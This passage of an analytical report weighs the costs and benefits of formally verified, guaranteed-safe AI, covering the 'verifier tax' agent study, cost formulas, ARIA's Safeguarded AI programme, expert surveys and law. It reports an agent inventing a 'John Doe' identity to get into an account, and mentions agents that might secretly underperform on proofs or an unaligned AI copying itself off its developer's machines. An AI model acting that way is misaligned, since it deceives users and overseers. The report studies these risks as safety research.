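The work also took considerable human effort. Hickey, a formal methods specialist who once helped build a proof system, worked for about 37 hours over just under five days near the end, or nearly eight hours a day. He calculated how much verification had added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the figure when a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52. In one of his three runs, the work cost 10 to 100 times as much as it would have without verification, a range he had hoped to rule out.

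Hickey has published the code and proofs, so anyone can check them with Lean. Checking that the theorems state the properties a user of the processor would want would take much longer, and the measurements of time and cost are his own. Neither his study nor Yao's measures the cost of verifying software that a company already sells, with independent experts reviewing the specification. Fisher and colleagues warn that existing software is harder to verify than software designed alongside its proof.

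### The verifier tax

A gatekeeper can also reduce how much work an AI agent completes. Suppose a task takes 100 actions and the gatekeeper refuses 1% of safe actions. If refusals are independent and the agent never recovers from a refusal, it will finish about 37% of tasks. If it recovers from half of the refusals, it will finish about 61%.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The 2,970 runs covered 165 tasks and two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

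Some runs had no verifier, while in others a verifier checked each proposed action and could send it back for revision up to three times. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, so it offered no formal guarantee. A separate program later searched the records for violations.

The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier had the written rules.

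| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Tasks completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. That highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the model completed only 0.6% of tasks safely. The researchers conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find a safe alternative.

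That is probably only part of the explanation. The later audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs, with and without a verifier combined. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a text-only verifier can't reliably detect whether such details came from the customer. The 94.1% may therefore leave out many violations that the verifier missed.

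The results also don't show that blocking actions greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. The verifier made little difference to completion in three of the four settings, and agents rarely succeeded even without it. In runs with some form of verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the only errors were verifier rejections.

The clearest drawback was the extra computing. The agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one, though some of the increase came from a planning step that Sah and colleagues added at the same time.

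Results from two small models on one benchmark are weak evidence of how a stronger agent would perform under a formal gatekeeper. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but note that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

There is also evidence that a gatekeeper can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) replaced the language-model verifier with short programs that compared each proposed action with the database. In its tests, these checks raised safety and task success because they stopped mistakes that would have left the database in a state the agent couldn't recover from. Such programs can also help with the "John Doe" problem by checking whether a name or number appeared earlier in the conversation.

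### Which costs are falling

The cost of finding proofs is falling fast, although the evidence is much better for benchmark problems and mathematics than for large software products. Maintenance should become cheaper too, because much of it is finding new proofs after a change. But AI could do little to reduce the work of noticing that the world has changed and deciding what the system should now do.

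The effort needed to produce specifications and world models is falling more slowly. AI can draft them and look for contradictions, but people still have to decide what they want and check that the formal version matches it. Language models often make mistakes when translating what people want into formal terms. Hickey's method reflects this by reserving human attention for statements, designs and decisions.

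As proofs take less effort, this human work makes up more of the total. In the seL4 project, writing the specifications took about 4% of the combined effort of specification and kernel proof. If AI had cut the proof effort to a tenth, that share would have been about 31%. For a system that screens DNA orders, the world model might take ten person-years instead of half of one. Cutting the proof from 11 person-years to about one would then reduce the total only from 21 person-years to about 11. Several developers could share the work of building such a model, but each would still have to check that it fitted their own system.

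A model of biology also needs evidence from experiments, which take time even if computers can produce proofs quickly. A wrong model could be more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce, because developers might use it to certify many systems before anyone noticed the mistake.

Making proofs easier to produce would recover some lost performance. The seL4 team could verify the faster response to interrupts, and other engineers could use designs that are now too complicated to verify. But the self-driving car would still have to stay below 8 km/h even if the proof took no work, because its limit came from a cautious world model.

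## How do proponents weigh the cost against the danger?

Proponents accept that formal assurance is expensive, and argue that the harm it could prevent would cost far more. Their comparison fits into a simple formula. Formal assurance pays when:

(p_weak − p_formal) × L > C + B

Here p_weak is the yearly probability of a severe failure under weaker assurance, and p_formal is the probability with a formal guarantee. L is the loss if the failure happens, C is the extra yearly cost of the guarantee, and B is the yearly value of the benefits people give up to get that guarantee.

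Suppose a guarantee would lower the yearly probability of a failure costing £10 billion from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from £100 million to £10 million a year, so the guarantee is worth having if its cost and the benefits given up total less than £90 million a year.

### Poor models and permanent losses

The figure for p_formal has to be the real probability of failure, which may be much higher than the one on the certificate. If the world model leaves out half of the risk, the guarantee cuts the half it covers from 0.5% to 0.05% a year, but the other 0.5% remains. The total risk is then 0.55% a year, and the guarantee is worth at most £45 million a year. If the model covered only a tenth of the risk, the guarantee would be worth at most £9 million a year.

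Estimates of p_weak for advanced AI are mostly guesswork. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has dropped from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%, according to the notes for The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*. The two men may define disaster differently, and neither figure is a yearly rate for a single system. But numbers like these can give very different answers when put into the formula.

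A permanent loss justifies much higher spending on prevention. Suppose the failure would destroy something that produces £10 billion of value every year, and nobody could rebuild it. If people discount future value by 3% a year, and the chance of losing it stays at 1% a year, that stream of value is worth about £250 billion today. The same fall in risk then justifies spending up to about £2.25 billion a year, 25 times as much as before.

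Permanent harm also prevents operators from learning from failure. An operator who can recover might reasonably start with weaker assurance and add a guarantee after the first accident, but this doesn't work if that accident causes permanent harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro ask how much it is worth to prevent human extinction: "$1 trillion? $50 trillion?" They give world output in 2023 as $105 trillion. Their question leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. If people valued survival at ten times that output, spending $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.1 percentage points. It could easily be worthwhile, but the same reasoning supports any other project that would reduce the risk as much for the same money, so it doesn't show that the money should go to proofs.

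### Spreading the cost over many systems

A safety tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with adopting a safety measure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a high safety tax encourages developers to cut corners. They presume that a developer would have to pay for a rigorous set of tests again with every new system, whereas a good specification and a scalable verification method could serve many systems.

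Suppose a shared world model, specification and verifier cost £50 million to build, verifying each system then costs £1 million, and a conventional evaluation costs £3 million per system.

| Systems | Formal assurance | Conventional evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £60 million | £30 million |
| 25 | £75 million | £75 million |
| 100 | £150 million | £300 million |

Each verified system saves £2 million, so the approach breaks even at 25 systems.

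The result is sensitive to the price of the alternative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives loose estimates for outside audits of AI companies, from $300,000–$600,000 for the most basic level to several million dollars a year for the most intensive. The £3 million in the example is therefore plausible only for a very thorough evaluation. At £1.5 million per evaluation, formal assurance would need 100 systems to break even, and at £1 million or less it would never break even. Auditors may also be able to automate their work and reuse their equipment, which would let developers spread the cost of audits as well as proofs.

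The example also assumes that verified systems need no other tests. If each one still needed £1 million of tests to check that the world model matched reality, the saving would halve and the break-even point would rise to 50 systems. On the other hand, the example assumes that both kinds of assurance are equally good. If formal assurance prevents more harm, it can be worth buying even when it costs more.

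Someone also has to pay the first £50 million. If one company paid it alone, its rivals might use the same specification for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to go first. If a government or a group of companies paid for the shared part, developers would no longer face a safety tax, because the approach with guarantees would cost each of them £1 million and the alternative £3 million.

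### When specifications cannot be reused

Reuse works best when the AI system changes but its job stays the same. In the grid battery example, the operator could replace the AI model every few months and keep the same gatekeeper, because the network's limits don't depend on which model proposes the commands.

A new job usually needs a new specification, since what counts as safe depends on the setting. Load limits for a battery, for example, are no use for a household robot. Even for the same job, engineers may have to repair the proof when the requirements change or a new model has to take new kinds of action.

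More capable planners need more accurate specifications. A rule that worked for 24 systems may have a gap that the 25th is the first to exploit. Reusing old specifications for new models produces savings, but it is riskiest when the new models are much more capable. A flaw in a shared specification would also affect every system that relies on it.

Another limit is that a certificate for an AI model wouldn't show that the products other companies build on it are safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants to use a frontier model. As is common in safety engineering, RobotCorp has to write a safety justification for its own product. It can draw on the model developer's justification, if there is one, and add functions to its robots to deal with any concerns. A certificate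 for the model would therefore save RobotCorp some of this work.

### Can guaranteed systems compete?

The benefits forgone, B, are small if guaranteed systems can do the same work as systems without guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues think GS AI could plausibly remain competitive. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing neural networks with verified code. They argue that the great strength of neural networks is learning. Once a network is trained, it is only one way of running a calculation, and ordinary code might run it just as efficiently.

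This depends on getting what the network has learned into code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge. He reports that AI systems given a formal specification produced verified programs for 82% of problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Yao's agents later did much better in Lean, on a different set of problems. However, all these tests start from a specification, and nobody has one for recognising a face or holding a conversation. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would happily use the software where it does, but expects that some tasks will still need machine learning and carry its risks.

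Guarantees could also open new markets. ARIA hopes they would let AI work in areas where a person now has to oversee every step. In an earlier example, reviewing a million actions a day took about 350 people. At £40,000 each, they would cost £14 million a year, so a guarantee that safely replaced them could pay for a large part of itself.

Ammann's critics asked what share of economically valuable work could pass such checks. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple has since estimated that 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually come from work on problems specified so tightly that only one answer is acceptable. That would be roughly $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year, based on world output in 2023.

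This market would be enormous, but it would leave out at least 88% of the economy. If governments allowed only systems with this kind of guarantee, B would include most of what AI could do in the rest of the economy. If they also allowed other systems, B would be much smaller, but most of the economy would still have to rely on weaker assurance to control the risks.

### The value of partial success

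Dalrymple and colleagues argue that GS AI would be useful even if its most ambitious versions failed. They say verified sensors, remote off-switches and secure software could all work without a model of society or a definition of harm. They emphasize protecting power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure, where a cyberattack could do catastrophic damage.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that formal verification can't remove every risk but can eliminate whole classes of security flaw, whereas a patch fixes one flaw at a time. Ammann adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI tool for finding bugs helps attackers as much as defenders. Verified software could give defenders a more lasting advantage because it would have fewer bugs for either side to find.

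Suppose a fifth of the 1% yearly risk in the first example comes from one kind of software flaw, and verification would reduce that part tenfold. That reduction would be worth £18 million a year, even if the other four-fifths stayed the same. If attackers switched to other methods and this halved the benefit, it would still be worth £9 million a year.

One commenter on Ammann's post agrees that better software security would be great but says "it's not really an AI safety agenda", though it can be part of one. Another replies that the leading AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. The second commenter seems right to count security as part of AI safety, because much of a careful company's other safety work is wasted if its model can be stolen and misused.

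### Certificates between parties who do not trust each other

A regulator, or a rival company or government, can check a proof certificate without trusting the company that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties. They write that several treaties were ratified largely because each side could verify that the others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

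For AI, Ammann suggests certifying that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the model or the training method. If a company instead relied on its own tests to show that it hadn't crossed a red line, it would probably have to share a lot of sensitive data before a rival believed it.

A certificate covers only the machines it describes. A country could prove that one cluster had stayed within the limit while it trained a larger model on a second, secret cluster. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with undeclared sites. Certificates could make an agreement much easier to monitor, but its members would still need ways to look for hidden hardware.

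### The only path, or part of a portfolio?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They infer from the earlier claim about Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, a powerful AGI may well find a way to violate it.

Another problem with the argument is that a flaw can exist without anyone being able to find it in practice. Some guess will always open a lock with a 256-bit key, but an attacker who had made a trillion trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10^35 of the possible keys. People rely on such encryption every day, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to finding the key.

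Tegmark and Omohundro also give an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. A system might be safe without a proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary could fake. This is a good reason to prefer proofs when the adversary controls much of the evidence. But people also need evidence to judge the world model, and an adversary could try to corrupt that evidence too.

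They also state the claim more cautiously, saying that theirs is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. This is nearly true by definition. It leaves open how risky the other paths are, and the comparison of costs depends on that risk.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) takes a less definite position. Its abstract argues for "the necessity of this approach" and the inadequacy of the main alternatives, but its discussion recommends a portfolio of methods, from low-effort tests to ambitious proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Developers could then layer the best methods available at any time. The paper also concedes that GS AI may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee.

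Taken literally, the necessity claim conflicts with that concession, since an approach isn't necessary if another can do the same job. The paper is consistent if it means that the most dangerous systems need some quantitative guarantee and that GS AI is a promising way to provide one, which is roughly the position in its discussion section. A portfolio of approaches then makes sense because less dangerous systems may not need a guarantee and researchers don't know which route will work.

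A highly dangerous system might be ready before any guarantee of its safety is. If a guarantee is required, developers have to keep the system switched off. If they only have to use the best methods available, they might release it after thorough tests. The first rule follows more naturally from the paper's requirement that developers demonstrate safety above certain thresholds, but it makes GS AI a much more restrictive policy than the word "portfolio" suggests.

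Hatfield-Dodds makes a related complaint in a comment on Ammann's post. He says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates. His point matters for the formula because a fair comparison has to use the same system on both sides, rather than set the loss from an uncontrolled AGI against the cost of verifying a battery controller.

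### Delay and competition

Critics object that people lose the benefits of a system while they wait for a proof. Suppose the system in the first example would produce £200 million of benefits a year, and verification would delay it by six months. The delay would forfeit £100 million of benefits but avoid half a year of the 1% risk, which is worth £50 million, leaving a net loss of £50 million. The guarantee would make up that loss in under seven months of use, before counting its other costs. If the system produced £2 billion a year, perhaps by speeding up medical research, making up the loss would take more than ten years.

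Tegmark replies that controllable tools could give people much of what they want from AI, including cures for cancer, if people took the time to develop them. Proponents can add that a delay is usually reversible and a catastrophe may not be. But a delay isn't reversible for patients who die before a treatment arrives, so this argument is strongest when the possible catastrophe is very large.

Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose five companies each contribute 0.2 percentage points to the 1% yearly risk. If one of them gets a guarantee that cuts its share tenfold, the total falls only to 0.82%. The benefit to society is £18 million a year instead of £90 million, and it will be smaller still if customers move to the other four.

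Tegmark and Omohundro propose making the rule universal. They compare it to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic, because all sufficiently powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. According to Transformer, Russell has also said he thinks safe AI is possible but won't come without regulation.

Enforcement would be easiest if dangerous models needed huge data centres. Omohundro worries that small models running on phones may soon be powerful enough to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that even a world of verified tools would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry it out.

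Some proponents have changed their plans. ARIA says two things have shifted since its original plan, including the prospects for timely international consensus. Dalrymple, who has left the programme, no longer thinks a general slowdown is realistic, partly because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he still believes in the engineering but sees a different use for it. He expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems to become common, and he wants the well-behaved ones to use proofs to establish trust and defend themselves together.

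Competition weakens the case for verified defences much less. A power grid with fewer security flaws is safer from every company's AI, including AI from companies that ignore the rules, so such defences become more useful as rivals become more careless.

### False confidence and better uses of the effort

A certificate can also make people careless. In the earlier example, the world model covered half of the 1% risk, and the guarantee reduced the total to 0.55%. Suppose the operator is so reassured that it cuts back on monitoring, and the uncovered risk doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The total is then 1.05%, higher than the 1% risk without a guarantee.

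Ammann replies that GS AI doesn't promise complete safety. People can challenge its stated assumptions, and a monitor can check them during use. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the assumptions and the monitor checks whether they hold. Still, a manager or minister who hears "guaranteed safe" may never ask what the assumptions are. One commenter who works on GS AI describes it as a few layers of protection among many, all imperfect, and suggests that if others share this view, the name is a misnomer.

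The remaining objection is that other work would do more good sooner. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because its makers still have to convince people that it matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also calls GS AI "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered, and says he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter called this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the idea.

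Threat modelling and GS AI overlap more than this dispute suggests, because building a good world model requires first asking what could go wrong. The safety budget could also grow, so spending more on proofs needn't mean spending less on tests. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. Proofs and tests may still compete for the same few experts.

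The value of an investment also depends on its timing, because early work on proofs can become unnecessary when general-purpose models learn to do the same job. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop funding specialised AI systems built to use its tools and concentrate on the tools themselves, because frontier AI had improved faster than expected. The tools, world models and specifications that general-purpose models would need are probably a safer investment.

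Formal assurance also has to beat the best alternative, and the simple formula can miss this comparison if p_weak describes current practice. Suppose better monitoring costs £10 million a year and lowers the risk of the £10 billion failure from 1% to 0.3%, a net gain of £60 million. A guarantee costs £50 million and lowers the risk to 0.1%, a net gain of £40 million. Both are better than doing nothing, but monitoring is the better buy. Once monitoring is in place, even a guarantee that removed all the remaining risk would be worth only £30 million a year, less than the £50 million it costs.

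If the loss were £100 billion, though, the same monitoring would leave an expected loss of £300 million a year. A guarantee that lowered the risk from 0.3% to 0.1% would then be worth £200 million a year, four times its cost.

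## Who is pursuing or requiring guarantees?

The UK research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme's plans have changed a great deal since it began, for reasons that are directly relevant to the case for guarantees.

### ARIA's original plan

In his 2024 plan, Dalrymple aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann, this demonstration was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

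The work had three parts. Some teams would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, others would develop AI systems to use them, and a third group would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for the AI systems. It intended to give the whole sum to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

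Companies usually sell access to frontier models through a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA hoped the applications would show that companies could instead sell useful solutions with quantitative guarantees, at much lower risk.

### Why the plan changed

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had thought. The capabilities of each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, as had METR's measurements. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

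ARIA moved the money to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity, but let first-round projects finish. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

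Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, then took over as director, while Dalrymple initially stayed on as a technical adviser. Her new thesis, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the change of course: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The faster progress is partly good news for proponents, but it leaves less time to finish the tools before very capable systems are in wide use.

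The declining chance of agreement is a more serious problem. ARIA says that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can help both legitimate users and attackers). A gatekeeper controls only the AI system behind it, so an electricity company that uses one is protected from its own AI but not from criminals who use an equally capable model without a gatekeeper. ARIA's response is to make society more resilient to AI that has no safety guarantee.

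This history doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible or too expensive. The cancelled round of applications might have provided evidence on that question. Without it, the claim that guaranteed systems can compete with ordinary ones in fields such as energy has been tested less than ARIA originally planned.

### What the programme builds now

The tools are meant to let many AI agents produce verified work while a small human team stays in control. Ammann divides them into four areas.

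**Theory** covers a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. Engineers already have many specialised notations, such as differential equations for motion and Petri nets for processes that run in parallel. ARIA wants a foundation for combining them. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of the SQL database ecosystem.

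**Infrastructure** means a database for models, specifications and proofs. It could reject any theorem without a valid proof, so users could rely on every theorem in it unless the checker or its axioms were wrong. Many agents could work on separate copies and merge their results. The database would also check changes incrementally, which could reduce the work of maintaining large proofs.

**Interaction** covers ways for people to write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them. The fourth area, **sociotechnical integration**, deals with questions such as how people with different attitudes to risk should agree on a limit, and why a regulator should accept someone else's proof.

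The first applications are in cybersecurity. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, but the effort of proving things had grown badly with the size of the system. Ammann thinks AI can change this, and that AI-assisted attacks make the work urgent. Dalrymple told ARIA that results also come faster in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. (Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.)

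Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control have connections that once ran over dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall would protect the connection between two known points, whichever company's AI the attacker used.

He also hopes AI companies will train their models on the open-source tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

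By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their key properties and clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. Teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team would attack each verified system. ARIA expected to fund only a few projects this way and might fund none in some rounds. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call that closed in July.

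The programme assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. A proof checker would not detect whether an agent had drafted a subtly wrong specification or had secretly put less effort into the proofs that would constrain it.

### What experts think is worth verifying

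In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* ranked possible projects in AI security. At a workshop, fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. The organisers also counted how many groups were already working on each one.

One of the 68 projects, listed in the published agenda as "formal verification of security properties", was to develop provable ways of stopping an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself off its developer's computers. It ranked ninth for importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

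The importance ranking is fragile. The organisers converted the ratings to a scale on which a 5 became 100 points, a 4 became 10 and a 3 became 1. Formal verification averaged 35.2, the score it would get if 28% of the experts gave it a 5 and the rest gave it a 4. If one expert had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have lost at least six points and dropped out of the top ten. However, the experts disagreed about it less than about the average project.

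The cost-effectiveness score was importance divided by effort and by one plus the number of existing projects. Formal verification scored 0.03, while a website collecting security resources came first with 2.29, although the experts considered the website much less important. A project can score low without being hard if many groups already work on it. With nine existing projects, the score is a tenth of what it would be with none, for the same effort.

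The projects the agenda recommends under this heading are mostly about the computers and networks around AI. They include network equipment that provably limits how much data an agent can upload, and logs that are guaranteed to be complete. Some of this may be easier inside an AI company than in an ordinary data centre. A company that runs its own agents has less need to hide their traffic from the data centre's operator, so verified equipment can inspect it. One of the agenda's co-authors helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could profit from these recommendations. RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for this kind of bias.

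An earlier survey asked about a much wider range of research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only areas in fields they knew. They said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
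- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The overall ranking multiplies the two average scores and includes the 76 areas with enough answers.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
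| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 49 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |

Formal verification of AI systems ranks 43rd for importance and joint 61st for tractability. The 11 people who rated it came fairly close to agreeing that it would significantly reduce severe harm, but were nearly neutral on whether $10 million would achieve much. That question disadvantages long, expensive projects. O'Brien and colleagues found more disagreement about verifiable architectures than about any other area, so that area's middling average reflects a split between enthusiasts and sceptics.

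The answers predate much of the recent progress in automated proving. Specialists might now give formal verification a higher score for tractability.

In the survey, monitoring and verification built into hardware scored lower for importance than formal verification of AI systems but higher for tractability, so the results don't show a simple preference for verifying hardware. The survey and the 2026 agenda involved different people and used different scales and questions, so the gap between 54th place and ninth place isn't evidence that support rose.

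The projects organisations now propose are clearer evidence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres that would protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the system into zones, adds devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between zones. These measures are meant to protect the model from theft and tampering, but they wouldn't establish that its answers were safe.

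ARIA's change of direction and the recommendations in *AI Security Priorities* suggest that support for verifying the software and hardware around AI is broader than support for guaranteeing how a general-purpose model behaves. A limit on uploads is much easier to define than good behaviour, and a company can adopt one without waiting for its rivals. Someone can also support this kind of verification while rejecting the claim that powerful AI needs a formal guarantee before release.

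### What the law requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require a formal proof for general-purpose models or set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold determines which models the rules cover but doesn't set a required level of safety.

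The Act comes closer to a numerical standard in its rules for high-risk uses, which include safety components in electricity and water supplies. Once those rules apply, developers will have to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, requiring only that they suit the system's purpose, and it requires tests instead of proofs.

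California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. To count as a catastrophe under the act, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing the risk of such incidents. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but sets a 72-hour deadline.

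The FAA's rules for aircraft specify both how severe a failure is and how rarely it may happen. California's law quantifies severity but sets no limit on probability. A developer could comply with a framework that contained no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, if it met the law's other requirements. A company that paid for a formal guarantee would still have to publish the same framework and report the same incidents, so the law gives it little reason to buy one.
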